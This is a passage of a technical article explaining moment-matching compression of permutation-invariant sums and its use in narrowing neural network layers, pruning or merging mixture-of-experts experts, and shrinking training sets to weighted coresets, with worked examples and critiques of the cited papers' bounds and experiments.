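| Σ exp(w) | 31.19 | 32.88 |

Adding a third of the null vector instead of subtracting it would remove point 1 and leave weights 4/3, 2 and 2/3 on points 0, 2 and 3. When both directions are possible, a simple rule is to take the one that changes the weights less, though in this example both change the weights equally.

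With more objects, the step is repeated until N remain. Bělík and colleagues note that N is the best possible bound in general, although some sets can be replaced by fewer objects and the procedure may not find that smaller replacement. Moving the objects can also reduce the number needed. For example, the two points 1.5 ± √1.25, with weight 2 each, match the four original points in total weight, sum, sum of squares and sum of cubes.

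*The proof of Tchakaloff's Theorem* shows that the theorem holds for any distribution whose moments up to order k exist, not only for finite sets. So if an infinitely wide layer in the mean-field limit has finite moments up to order k, some layer of at most N weighted units has the same moments.

### Why the error is small in a tight cluster

Most functions of interest are not polynomials, but smooth functions are close to polynomials over short distances. The Taylor series of exp(0.1w) begins

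1 + 0.1w + 0.005w² + 0.000167w³ + …

The reduction preserves the sums of the first three terms exactly. The sum of cubes rises by 2, so the fourth term contributes 0.00033 of the total error of 0.00039.

Applying exp(0.1w) to the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 is the same as applying exp(w) to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The last two rows of the table therefore show the same function on two clusters, one a tenth as wide as the other. The error is 1.69 on the wider cluster and 0.00039 on the narrower one, a reduction by a factor of more than 4,000.

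In general, suppose a cluster has diameter r and we preserve its moments up to order k. Expanding φ around a point in the cluster, all terms up to order k keep the same sum. The first term that can change is of order r^(k+1) per unit of weight. Since the total weight is n, a cluster's weight is at most n, and the error from reducing it is at most of order

n · r^(k+1).

### Why there must be tight clusters

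Many objects in a bounded region cannot all be far apart. If 10,000 objects lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and the cube is divided into 1,024 equal cells, the average cell holds 9.8 objects, so at least one cell holds ten or more. In one dimension, this cell is about 0.001 long, and in two dimensions it is a square with sides of length 1/32. In ten dimensions, its sides have length 1/2, so the ten objects may be hardly closer together than any others.

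For fixed k, the same argument shows that among s objects in a fixed region, some cluster of N + 1 has a diameter of order s^(−1/m) or less. The algorithm finds such a cluster, removes one of its objects while preserving the moments, and repeats until n′ objects remain.

When s objects are left, one removal costs at most order n · s^(−(k+1)/m). If k + 1 is greater than m, adding up all the removals gives a total error of at most order

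n · (n′)^(1 − (k+1)/m).

A large enough k therefore allows compression to n^a objects for any a between 0 and 1. The error vanishes as n grows if k > (1 + 1/a)m − 1. For √n objects, k > 3m − 1 is enough.

For m = 2, the smallest such k is 6, and N is 28. For m = 10, the smallest k is 30, and N is 847,660,528. The method always keeps at least N objects, so for m = 10 it can get down to √n objects only when n is at least about 7 × 10¹⁷.

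### Down to a power of the logarithm

Raising k makes the error in each cluster smaller but requires larger clusters, because each must hold more than N objects. The best k grows like (n′)^(1/m). Apart from a less important power of n′, the error is then at most of order

n · exp(−b(n′)^(1/m)),

for some constant b > 0. To keep the error below ε, it is enough to keep a number of objects of order (log(n/ε))^m. If ε is a fixed power of 1/n, this is of order (log n)^m.

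At the best k, a cluster contains a sizable share of the remaining objects, so clustering helps little. A bound by Piazzon and colleagues leads to the same rate more directly, without clusters. Let p be the polynomial of degree k closest to φ on the region, and let E be the largest difference between them. The compression does not change the sum of p. The weighted sum of φ − p is at most nE in size, both before and after compression, so the sum of φ changes by at most 2nE.

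If φ is analytic on the region and slightly beyond it, E shrinks on average by at least a constant factor each time k increases by one. A k proportional to log(n/ε) is therefore enough, and N grows like k^m.

For illustration, suppose E = 2^(−k) and the sum of φ may change by at most 0.01. The number of objects that this argument guarantees to be enough is:

| Coordinates per object | n = 10⁶ (k = 28) | n = 10¹² (k = 48) |
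|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 49 |
| 2 | 435 | 1,225 |
| 3 | 4,495 | 20,825 |
| 5 | 237,336 | 2,869,685 |
| 10 | no reduction | 52,179,482,355 |

With three coordinates, fewer than 5,000 objects can replace a million. With ten, the guarantee is useless for a million objects because it requires about 473 million to replace them. For a trillion objects, it still requires 5% of them.

Numerical integration also replaces a distribution with a few weighted points, and it shows a similar pattern. Kritzer, Pillichshammer and Woźniakowski (2014), in *Tractability of multivariate analytic problems*, survey classes of analytic functions for which the number of points needed to reach error ε grows only like a power of log(1/ε). They caution that with many variables, it is unclear how small ε must be before this slow growth begins.

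### Why no method does better for all functions

Wang and colleagues also prove that (log n)^m is the best possible rate, apart from a constant factor, if one weighted set has to work for every smooth function. Their hard case is a set of n objects spread evenly through a region, with no unusually tight clusters.

Suppose someone has compressed this set to n′ objects. An opponent then chooses a polynomial q that is zero at every remaining object but not everywhere. A polynomial of degree k in m variables has C(m + k, k) coefficients, and each remaining object imposes one linear condition on them. Such a q therefore exists once C(m + k, k) exceeds n′, which happens at a k of order (n′)^(1/m).

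The opponent's function is g = q². Its sum over the compressed set is zero for any choice of weights. In the worked example, the remaining points are 0, 1 and 3, so the opponent can take q(w) = w(w − 1)(w − 3). At the deleted point, q(2) = −2, so the sum of g is 4 over the original points and 0 over the compressed ones.

A polynomial of degree k whose largest absolute value on the region is 1 cannot be extremely small on most of it. Wang and colleagues use this fact to show that the two sums differ by at least

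A · n · exp(−B(n′)^(1/m)),

where A and B are positive constants. This difference can vanish only if n′ is at least of order (log n)^m.

The constant in their lemma about the size of polynomials is too strong. It implies that |w| is at least 1/2 on three quarters of the interval from −1 to 1, but the correct share is half. A weaker constant is enough for the theorem.

The bound still holds if we move the objects or allow negative weights, because q is zero wherever the remaining objects are. But it depends on the opponent choosing the function last. If φ is known in advance and has L coordinates, the null-vector procedure can preserve the total weight and the L sums of φ. This leaves at most L + 1 objects and introduces no error, even if φ is not smooth.

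For example, the points 0 and 3 with weights of about 2.067 and 1.933 reproduce Σ exp(0.1w) = 4.6764 exactly. They are a poor substitute for other purposes, since their weighted sum of squares is 17.4 instead of 14. Moment matching is useful when the function is not yet known, or when one compressed set must work for many functions.

The bound also concerns the worst arrangement of objects. A set that consists of a few dense clusters can often be compressed further.

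### The assumptions

Both φ and ρ must be smooth enough to have Taylor series. ReLU has no Taylor series at zero, where its graph has a kink, and preserving more moments cannot in general make up for this. *Optimal Approximation of Zonoids and Uniform Approximation by Shallow Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2023) studies |x·w|, which equals ReLU(x·w) + ReLU(−x·w). The task is to replace a distribution of unit vectors w with n′ weighted vectors while keeping the average of |x·w| nearly the same for every unit vector x.

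Siegel proves that an error of order (n′)^(−1/2 − 3/(2(m−1))) is always achievable. An earlier lower bound shows that no method can improve on this power for evenly spread vectors. The exponent is −1.25 for m = 3 and −0.65 for m = 11, so halving the error takes about 1.7 and 2.9 times as many objects respectively, compared with four times for random sampling. The error still falls only as a fixed power of n′, far more slowly than in the smooth case. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect their conclusions to hold for many ReLU networks, because compression worked well in their experiments with them.

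Permutation invariance alone does not guarantee a sum decomposition that stays the same as n changes. Wang and colleagues cite Tabaghi and Wang's *Universal Representation of Permutation-Invariant Functions on Vectors and Tensors* (2023) for the claim that smooth functions have smooth sum decompositions. But that paper's main result guarantees only that φ and ρ are continuous, which is weaker than having a Taylor series. Its latent dimension is 2nm for sets whose elements a continuous function can tell apart, so it also grows with n.

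For some functions, this growth is unavoidable. Wagstaff and colleagues showed that even the maximum of n numbers has no continuous sum decomposition with a latent dimension below n. The theorem therefore does not cover the exact maximum, but it covers averages of smooth functions, because one coordinate of φ can count the objects and ρ can divide by the count.

The error estimate also requires the slope of ρ to stay bounded as the sum grows. If ρ(s) = s² and the sum is proportional to n, the error is larger by a factor of order n. This hardly affects the (log n)^m rate, because log(n²) is only twice log n. But if ρ(s) = exp(s), the slope can grow exponentially with n, and the argument no longer guarantees any compression for a fixed absolute error.

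The objects must be **bounded**, meaning they all lie in a region whose size does not depend on n. The whole numbers from 1 to n break this rule. Neighbours are always 1 apart, however large n is, so tight clusters never form. Normally distributed objects break it only mildly, since the largest of a million standard normal numbers is typically about 5.

The constants in the theorem depend on m, the number of coordinates, and the proof treats m as fixed while n grows. In a network with several wide hidden layers, however, m grows with the width.

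Structure in the data can reduce the effective number of coordinates. Piazzon and colleagues count only polynomials that differ on the given objects. For k = 5, points in ten-dimensional space normally require 3,003 sums, but six are enough if the points all lie on one line. Points in the plane require 21 sums, while points on a circle require 11. The smaller count does not automatically apply to data that lie only near such a line or circle.

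### How large the error is in practice

To test the error rate, Wang and colleagues used a smooth function of n random objects, the average of sigmoid(w·x) over all objects w and ten random vectors x. They kept a tenth of the objects, or N if that was more, and repeated the test 20 times for each setting. For various values of m and k, the error fell approximately like

n^(−(k+1)/m − 1/2).

The function is an average, so its bound is the theorem's bound for the sum divided by n. That is n^(1 − (k+1)/m), which is weaker than the measured rate by a factor of n^1.5.

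Two simplifications in the proof would account for this gap. First, the proof allows every cluster to have a weight of up to n, although the weight of a typical cluster here does not grow with n. This introduces a factor of n. Second, the proof sums the clusters' errors as if they all had the same sign. If the signs are random, the errors of about n clusters largely cancel and their sum grows only like √n, which accounts for the remaining factor of √n.

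A rate of this form was already known in approximation theory. *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths* (Siegel and Xu, 2021) considers networks whose units depend smoothly on m parameters. If s is the order of smoothness, n′ units can achieve an error of order (n′)^(−1/2 − s/m). With s = k + 1, this is the rate that Wang and colleagues measured. In Siegel and Xu's theorem, the approximating network can use any units, whereas moment matching can use only the original ones.

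The advantage over random sampling depends strongly on m. At the measured rate with m = 2 and k = 5, using ten times as many objects reduces the error by a factor of about 3,000, compared with about 3 for random sampling. With m = 100 and k = 1, the factor is 3.3, hardly better than random sampling.

A second test used the average of 1/(A + w·x), with A = 1.05 for one coordinate (m = 1) and A = 2.05 for two (m = 2). This time, the number of remaining objects grew only like (log n)^m. It was 120 log n for m = 1 and 20 (log n)² for m = 2, or about 1,400 and 2,700 objects for n = 100,000. The error oscillated but fell overall as n grew, even though a shrinking share of the objects remained.

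This test gives only limited support for the (log n)^m rate. It covers only one and two coordinates, because larger cases take too much computation, and each point averages only five random instances. Wang and colleagues also tried different values of k and kept the one with the smallest measured error, which someone who compresses a set before knowing the function cannot do.

### The cost of the computation

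Finding the null vectors takes most of the time. Wang and colleagues estimate the total work at about n · N² operations. For a million objects and k = 5, that is about 4 × 10⁸ operations with two coordinates and 9 × 10¹² with ten. On a personal computer, the running time for k = 5 was roughly proportional to n.

A naive version looks for a null vector of the whole set at every step, which is much slower because its running time grows like n². Bělík and colleagues instead work with a small group of objects at a time. They remove one object, bring in the next, and update the previous calculation rather than starting again. This takes memory of order N², regardless of n. They compressed a set of a billion points this way. The method ran about as fast as two standard alternatives, linear programming and nonnegative least squares, and its results were less sensitive to small changes in the input.

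Treating whole groups as single objects also saves time. *High order recombination and an application to cubature on Wiener space* (2010) divides the objects into 2N groups and replaces each group by the average of its moment vectors. The null-vector procedure then eliminates half of the groups, which removes about half of the objects. For a million objects with m = 2 and k = 5, about 16 rounds reduce the number to 21.

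Both of these faster methods preserve the moments of the whole set instead of grouping objects into tight clusters, so their accuracy depends on how well a single polynomial approximates φ over the whole region.

### The gap between the proof and the program

The error bounds of Wang and colleagues apply to a greedy method that always picks the tightest cluster of N + 1 objects. Finding this cluster is NP-hard in general, so their experiments use a method that first divides the objects into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each object to the nearest of several centres and then moves each centre to the average of its objects. The method reduces every cluster with more than N objects to N, and then forms new clusters from the remaining objects. When the number of objects is close to the target, it switches to an approximate version of the greedy method, based on a search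 for nearest neighbours.

Wang and colleagues have no comparably strong error bound for this hybrid. K-means keeps the average squared distance to the centres small, but individual clusters can still be wide, and the error in a cluster grows like the (k + 1)th power of its diameter.

The proof requires only a cluster whose diameter is of the right order, not the tightest one. Dividing the region into equal cells and picking any cell with more than N objects is quick and satisfies the theorem's conditions, as in the example with 1,024 cells. K-means may still give smaller errors on real data, because its clusters adapt to where the objects are, unlike a fixed grid.

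## Can a wide network be replaced by a narrow one?

A trained network often keeps its accuracy after most of its weights are deleted, a procedure called pruning. Training a network of the pruned size from new random weights usually works less well. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that the small network fails because it starts from the wrong weights. According to their hypothesis, a large network with random starting weights already contains a small subnetwork that can match the large network's accuracy when trained alone, in no more steps. They call this subnetwork a winning ticket and look for it as follows:

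1. Save the random starting weights and train the network.
2. Delete the weights closest to zero, for example a fifth of those in each layer.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
4. Repeat with the smaller network.

In a network with 266,000 weights trained on MNIST, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on examples held back from training) 38% earlier than the full network. With new random starting weights, the same ticket took 2.5 times as long and ended half a percentage point less accurate.

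Finding a ticket takes a lot of computation, because deleting a fifth of the remaining weights at a time takes about seven rounds of training to get down to 21%. Arora and Teuscher (2025) explain in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* that in deeper networks, the method works only if the weights are reset to the values they had slightly after the start of training. For a ResNet-20 cut to 1.44% of its weights, they report that the standard search takes 3,058 passes through the data and gives 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while their own search takes 320 passes and gives 80.3%.

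These tickets leave out individual weights, so a layer can lose most of its weights and keep its width. Wang and colleagues remove whole hidden units instead. Their "dynamical" version of the hypothesis is also stronger, because the small network's predictions must match the large network's throughout training. It differs from the "strong" lottery ticket hypothesis, in which the subnetwork works without any training (Kumar and Natale, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*).

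### Compressing the starting weights

Let θ₀ be the starting weights, T(θ₀) the weights after training, and f the network's prediction on some input. Training is equivariant, so reordering the starting units by a permutation P reorders the trained units in the same way. Since f ignores their order,

f(T(Pθ₀)) = f(PT(θ₀)) = f(T(θ₀)).

The trained network's prediction is therefore a permutation-invariant function of the starting weights. If this function satisfies the compression theorem's smoothness assumptions, on the order of (log(n/ε))^m weighted starting units are enough to keep the prediction within ε of the wide network's.

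The choice of units depends on neither the data nor the training method, whereas Frankle and Carbin have to train the large network first. Creating the wide layer may not even be necessary, because the moments of the distribution from which its weights are drawn are known in advance. Wang and colleagues suggest looking for starting weights that behave as if they were already compressed.

A compressed layer computes

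f(x) = Σ cⱼvⱼσ(wⱼ·x),

where cⱼ is the number of original units that unit j stands for. The factor cⱼ also appears in the gradients of vⱼ and wⱼ, although no single original unit had it in its gradient. The gradients must therefore be multiplied by 1/cⱼ.

In the earlier example, two identical ReLU units with all weights equal to 1 are trained on x = 1 and y = 4 with a learning rate of 0.1. One step changes every weight to 1.2, and the output rises from 2 to 2 × 1.2² = 2.88. A single unit with c = 2 also starts with an output of 2, but its gradients are −4 instead of −2, so without the correction its weights become 1.4 and its output 3.92. The correction reduces these to 1.2 and 2.88, the same values as in the two-unit network.

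We can store the result as an ordinary network by replacing each vⱼ with cⱼvⱼ. In the example, the outgoing weight becomes 2.4 and the factor c disappears. If we do this before training, plain gradient descent needs a learning rate of η/cⱼ for the incoming weights and cⱼη for the outgoing weight.

With Adam, the correction hardly matters as long as cⱼ remains a separate factor. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its size, so a constant factor cancels almost completely. Wang and colleagues saw no visible difference between training with and without the correction in their experiments with AdamW.

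### Two tests against random selection

In the first test, Wang and colleagues trained a layer of 10,000 ReLU units to learn a wavelike function of two inputs from 100,000 noisy examples. They also trained two smaller layers of 1,000 units each, one made by compressing the wide layer before training, matching moments up to order 5, and the other by selecting units from it at random. All three networks received the same batches in the same order. Under each of three update rules, the compressed network's loss was nearly indistinguishable from the wide network's throughout training.

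The random selection may be a weak baseline, because the paper does not mention reweighting the selected units. If each unit counts once instead of ten times, the narrow network's output starts out smaller and changes more slowly during training. Part of any gap would then come from the output's scale rather than the choice of units.

In a related experiment, they reduced layers of various widths n to about 16√n units (1,600 for n = 10,000). The loss fell as a power of the width, and compression roughly doubled the exponent. They matched moments only up to order 6, although their error bound would require an order of about 13.

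The second test used a single attention layer with 4,000 heads. Each sequence contained eight noisy points from a random function made of 16 straight pieces, followed by a new input, and the model had to predict the function's value at that input. The tokens had one coordinate and the heads had width 2, so each of a head's four matrices contained two numbers and m was 8. Matching moments up to order 3 reduced the layer to 800 heads, which again followed the full model closely. The baseline was 800 heads chosen at random.

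This test lasted only 250 gradient steps. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight typically moves by at most about 0.025 in that time. Small changes in thousands of heads can still change the output considerably, but the test gives little evidence about longer training in which the heads take on new roles.

Keeping a fifth of the heads does not test the (log n)^m rate either, because it cannot show how the required number of heads grows with n. For n = 4,000 and m = 8, (log n)^m is about 22 million, far more than the number of heads, though the unknown constant in front could make the required number smaller.

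### Layers of realistic size

In current language models, the objects have far more coordinates. A hidden unit with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has m = 8,192. The table shows how many objects moment matching may have to keep:

| Object | Coordinates (m) | Objects in the layer | To match the means | To match second moments too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit with two inputs, a bias and one output | 4 | 10,000 | 5 | 15 |
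| Head in the 4,000-head test | 8 | 4,000 | 9 | 45 |
| Hidden unit with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs | 8,192 | 16,384 | 8,193 | 33,566,721 |
| Head of width 64, tokens with 768 coordinates | 196,608 | 12 | 196,609 | about 19 billion |

The third row is for a layer four times as wide as its input, a common choice. Matching the means could halve the width of such a layer, but also matching second moments would require about 2,000 times as many units as the layer has. For the twelve heads in the last row, the method does not guarantee any reduction.

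Matching only the means is also inaccurate, because the units are not close together. Halving their region along just 14 of the 8,192 coordinates gives 16,384 cells, as many cells as there are units. If the error rate measured in low dimensions holds here, adding units would reduce the error practically no faster than in random sampling.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is too slow and needs too much memory in high dimensions. They argue that many high-dimensional objects lie near surfaces of much lower dimension, and cite estimates of about ten effective dimensions for language data. But those estimates concern data rather than weights, and even ten dimensions may be too many for a layer of 16,384 units, since (log 16,384)^10 is about 7 billion.

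The reply is weakest for the dynamical result, which compresses the weights before training. Ordinary starting weights are independent random numbers, so they spread across all the available dimensions. Low-dimensional inputs could help somewhat by making part of the incoming weights irrelevant, but all 4,096 outgoing weights would still count.

The theory also leaves open how far the layers of a deep network can be compressed. Wang and colleagues expect that each layer can shrink to a vanishing fraction of its width, but they do not know at what rate.

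The other question is whether the trained output is a smooth enough function of the starting weights. They expect it to be if every step is analytic and the number of steps stays finite as n grows. But long training can amplify small differences. One that grows by 5% per step is about 10²¹ times as large after 1,000 steps. In the limit, two almost identical starts can end in different minima with different outputs, and a function with such a jump has no Taylor series.

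### Choosing units with the data at hand

After training, the function to preserve is known, so the null-vector procedure can target it directly. D + 1 weighted units are then enough to reproduce a one-output network's outputs exactly on D training examples, whatever m is. For large D, this may not reduce the width, so in practice it matters how closely fewer units can approximate those outputs.

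*Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2020) studied a greedy method for one-hidden-layer networks that output the average of their units. The method starts with no units and repeatedly adds the one that lowers the training loss most. It may pick the same unit several times, which amounts to changing that unit's outgoing weight, as *How much pre-training is enough to discover a good subnetwork?* (2021) points out. Repeated picks therefore play the same role as cⱼ.

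After the greedy method has picked n′ units, its loss is at most of order 1/n′ above the best loss that any reweighting of the original units could reach. For random sampling, the gap to the original network's loss shrinks at the same rate. If the original network is large enough to fit the training data even when the target outputs change slightly, the greedy method's loss falls like 1/n′².

The greedy method improves on random sampling because it chooses each unit to correct the error left by the earlier ones. Suppose there is one training example, some units contribute 0, others contribute 1, and the right answer is 0.3. The greedy method always picks the unit that leaves the average closer to 0.3, so its error after n′ picks is at most 0.5/n′. With 100 picks, that is 0.005. A random sample of 100 units, 30% of which contribute 1 on average, typically misses by 0.046.

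Ye and colleagues confirmed the 1/n′² rate by pruning a trained network of 1,000 units on simulated data. Small networks trained from scratch followed the slower 1/n′ rate. The proof also covers large networks with random, untrained weights. In image networks, fine-tuning a pruned network worked much better than retraining it from new random weights, which agrees with Frankle and Carbin's finding that the inherited weights matter.

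The faster rate roughly requires more independent units than training examples, which is a demanding condition. The guarantee also concerns the loss on the training data, whereas moment matching is meant to preserve the output on every input.

*Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder, 2025) proves compression bounds for trained networks with any number of layers. The main error bound's only assumption about the data is that the inputs are bounded. The method multiplies a unit's weights by a random factor, which is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. The factor is 1 on average, so its first-order effect on the loss averages to zero. At each step, the method chooses the unit for which this would change the expected loss least and applies the factor to it. By the end, about a fraction p of the units in the pruned layers remain.

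The error becomes small if a pruned layer is much wider than the layer it feeds into. The required ratio can be extreme. For pruning individual weights, El Cheairi and colleagues require

(outputs/inputs) ≤ δ · p(1 − α)/(α(1 − p)) · (a/b)²,

where α is about 0.99, δ is an unspecified constant, a bounds how much any layer can stretch a vector, and b bounds the size of single weights relative to the layer's width. They measured a = 5.5 and b = 28.4 in TinyBERT, a small language model. To keep half the weights, a layer with these values would need about 2,600 times as many inputs as outputs, even if δ were 1. In the transformer layer considered above, the ratio is 4.

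Moderate widths may be enough in practice. El Cheairi and colleagues pruned networks trained on house prices and small images of digits, using settings that keep on average 37% of the weights or units in the pruned layers. The error fell steadily as the networks became wider. Their guarantee is for pruning that keeps a fixed fraction of the units, which is far more than (log n)^m for large n and fixed m, but the guarantee does not depend exponentially on the number of coordinates.

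### Merging parts of trained networks

A network can also be narrowed by merging similar units instead of deleting them. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) describes a way to do this without data. The method uses k-means to group units by their incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, then replaces each group with a single unit. In preliminary experiments, including the outgoing weights helped identify similar units.

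Suppose we replace a tight cluster of units with one unit that has the cluster's total weight and average position. Because this preserves both quantities, the error for a smooth function grows like the square of the cluster's diameter. Merging can therefore work well in high dimensions if training has made some units nearly identical, but not if the units are spread out like random weights.

Researchers have extended merging to language models. *DOTResize* (2025) uses optimal transport to merge neurons, which makes the layers narrower. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) merges entire feed-forward layers after reordering their hidden units to match. Feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a transformer's weights, not counting the token embeddings.

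The clearest comparison of merging with deletion comes from mixture-of-experts models, which replace a single feed-forward layer with many feed-forward networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and the layer sums their outputs, multiplied by weights called gates. Reordering the experts doesn't change the layer's output if their rows in the router are reordered the same way.

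Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, explain why merging two experts can fail even if their neurons are aligned. If the experts output fᵢ and fⱼ with gates gᵢ and gⱼ, their joint contribution is

gᵢfᵢ + gⱼfⱼ = (gᵢ + gⱼ)(r fᵢ + (1 − r)fⱼ), with r = gᵢ/(gᵢ + gⱼ).

The ratio r changes from token to token, but a merged expert uses a fixed mixture. Suppose the gates add up to 1, the experts output 10 and 0, and r is 0.9 for half the tokens and 0.1 for the rest. The right outputs are 9 and 1. The best fixed mixture always gives 5, so the squared error is 16 on every token. This calculation assumes that averaging two experts' weights averages their outputs, which is only approximately true.

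Deleting an expert causes an error only for tokens that would have used it, and the router can still adjust the remaining experts separately. Lasby and colleagues' method, REAP, deletes the experts whose outputs, multiplied by the gate, are smallest on average over the tokens sent to them. With half their experts deleted, two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, lost at most 2% of their accuracy on code generation.

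A newer merging method, REAM, avoids adding the gates. It ranks experts in the same way as REAP and merges the less important ones into the most important ones. To do so, it matches their neurons by solving an assignment problem and then averages the weights. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, compared the two methods on five tasks from a web-hosting company. The table shows the percentage of the original score that each compressed model kept:

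| Model and share of experts removed | Classification and extraction, REAP | Classification and extraction, REAM | Text generation, REAP | Text generation, REAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 25% | 101.5 | 97.7 | 93.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, 50% | 99.1 | 98.2 | 70.3 | 51.8 |
| Nemotron, 25% | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.9 | 51.6 |
| Nemotron, 50% | 79.9 | 79.0 | 42.8 | 28.5 |

Deletion was significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons and merging in two. Most of the damage to the longest texts, marketing emails, came from formatting failures such as invalid code or answers that never ended. Both methods keep almost the same experts, so the difference in results comes mainly from what they do with the rest. Reordering can line up two experts' neurons but cannot make the experts compute similar things.

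The result may depend on the examples used to rank and align the experts. Rasymas and Kvedaras compressed each model once per setting, with a single set of examples. REAM's developers, using the best of ten mixtures of examples, had reported slightly higher text-generation scores for REAM than for REAP on the same Qwen model with 25% of its experts removed.

Attention heads can be redundant without being similar. In four families of language models, *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear combinations of two to five other heads can accurately reconstruct a head's queries, keys and values. A model could therefore leave about half its heads out of the cache, which stores keys and values for earlier tokens, and recompute them when needed. This worked much better for keys than for values.

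This redundancy was absent in randomly initialized models and developed steadily during pretraining. Compression methods can therefore exploit it in a trained model but not in the starting weights.

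## Can a training set be shrunk in the same way?

The training loss is an average over examples, so the compression theorem also applies to datasets. The objects are now the examples, and m is the total number of coordinates in an input and its right answer.

Gradient descent on the full dataset uses the examples only through the gradient of this average loss. Reordering the examples doesn't change the first gradient, so it doesn't change the weights after the first step, the second gradient, or any later step. Every prediction of the trained network is therefore a permutation-invariant function of the training set.

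With small random batches, this holds only on average. If three examples have gradients 1, 2 and 6 and each batch contains one of them, a step uses 1, 2 or 6, and only the average over many draws equals the full gradient of 3. The result of a single run depends on the order in which examples are drawn. But reordering the dataset doesn't change how likely any sequence of examples is, so a prediction averaged over all possible runs is still permutation invariant.

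Each remaining example in a compressed dataset has a weight, which multiplies the example's loss in full-batch training. For training in smaller batches, Wang and colleagues instead draw examples with probabilities proportional to their weights, so the weights 2/3, 2 and 4/3 from the earlier example become probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

The compressed set has to work for every θ that training passes through, and each θ makes the loss ℓ(x, y, θ) a different function of the example. Moment matching suits this task because it selects objects the same way whatever the function is. If ℓ is smooth enough in x and y for all these θ, compression leaves the whole loss landscape nearly unchanged.

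### Exact compression for least squares

For linear regression, a small weighted set can preserve the landscape exactly. If a model predicts wx, its total squared error is

Σ(y − wx)² = Σy² − 2wΣxy + w²Σx².

The squared error of the line y = wx depends on the training set only through the sums Σy², Σxy and Σx². For the examples (1, 1), (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), these are 23, 12 and 7. The null-vector procedure can drop (1, 2) and give the remaining examples weights of 1/2, 7/6 and 4/3, which leaves all three sums unchanged. The error is therefore still 23 − 24w + 7w² for every w, and the best slope is still 12/7. The total weight falls from 4 to 3, but this doesn't affect the error because the total weight isn't in the formula.

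*Fast and Accurate Least-Mean-Squares Solvers* (Maalouf, Jubran and Feldman, 2019) uses Carathéodory's theorem to shrink a table with m columns to at most m² + 1 weighted rows that preserve every sum of products of two columns. For ten columns, that is at most 101 rows, even if the original table has a billion. Since xy and yx are the same product, m(m + 1)/2 + 1 rows are enough, or 56 for ten columns.

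A coreset is a weighted subset of the training set that preserves a loss, exactly or approximately. Maalouf and colleagues used their coreset to make standard regression software up to 100 times faster. One coreset can also be reused for many training runs, for example to test different regularization strengths.

### Ten thousand examples reduced to one thousand

The loss of a neural network is not a quadratic function of the example, so matching a few sums preserves it only approximately. Wang and colleagues tested how well matching works, using a random teacher network of 50 ReLU units. Each example had three numbers (m = 3), namely two inputs between −1 and 1 and the teacher's output plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. They trained a student network of the same shape on 10,000 such examples, on 1,000 weighted examples that matched their moments up to order 5, or on 1,000 chosen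 at random.

The student trained on the compressed set closely followed the one trained on all the data, while the student trained on the random subset did not. This held for both full-batch training and batches of 256. The test loss measured the difference between the students' outputs and the teacher's noiseless outputs on 100,000 new inputs.

Noise probably accounts for much of the difference. Averaging 10,000 labels reduces the noise from 3 to 0.03, but averaging a random 1,000 reduces it only to about 0.09. Moment matching preserves the full dataset's average label and its average products of labels and inputs, so the small set keeps much of the benefit of the larger sample.

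Random selection was the only baseline. With just two inputs, a simpler method might also do well, such as dividing the input square into 1,000 cells and averaging the roughly ten examples in each.

In a second test, they compressed datasets of various sizes n to 16√n examples, for instance from 10,000 to 1,600, matching moments up to order 6. They fitted the loss as a power of the number of examples used in training. Compression roughly doubled the exponent, as it had in the same test with hidden units.

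The doubling follows from algebra if compression loses no accuracy. Since n′ = 16√n, we have n = (n′/16)², and a loss proportional to n^(−α) equals a constant times (n′)^(−2α). The test therefore shows that compression lost little accuracy, even though the theorem does not cover ReLU networks.

It does not show that compression reduces computation, because every run used 2,048 batches of 512 examples, whatever the size of the dataset. Compression also takes about 84² ≈ 7,000 operations per original example when m = 3 and k = 6. One training pass through a network with about 200 weights takes roughly 1,200 operations per example, so compressing the data takes about as much computation as six passes.

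### From a power law to a stretched exponential

A neural scaling law describes how the loss falls as the dataset, the model or the amount of computation grows. For datasets, a common form is

L(n) = L₀ + (n₀/n)^α,

where L₀ is the loss that no amount of data removes. Wang and colleagues cite values of α between 0.1 and 0.3 for large language models. With α = 0.1, halving the removable part of the loss takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data.

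If n^a examples can replace n without a noticeable error, the exponent becomes α/a when we count only the examples kept. For a = 1/2, halving the removable loss then takes 32 times as many of them. If n′ = b(log n)^m examples are enough, then log n = (n′/b)^(1/m), and the removable loss is proportional to

n^(−α) = exp(−α(n′/b)^(1/m)).

This is a stretched exponential, which eventually falls faster than any power of n′.

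The derivation counts the examples used for training instead of the examples collected, but the loss is still that of a model trained on all n examples. Halving the loss still requires collecting 1,024 times as many examples, even if the model then trains on only 32 times as many. Shrinking the training set could reduce storage and the computation needed for training, especially when many models use the same data.

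This limits a comparison that Wang and colleagues use as motivation. They estimate that a child hears about 10⁸ words by the age of ten, whereas a large language model trains on about 10¹² tokens. By their calculation, raising α from 0.1 to 0.15 would close the gap. Compression cannot close it for someone who has only 10⁸ words, because choosing the right words requires having the 10¹² tokens first. They also propose collecting data that behave as if already compressed, but have not shown how to do this for text.

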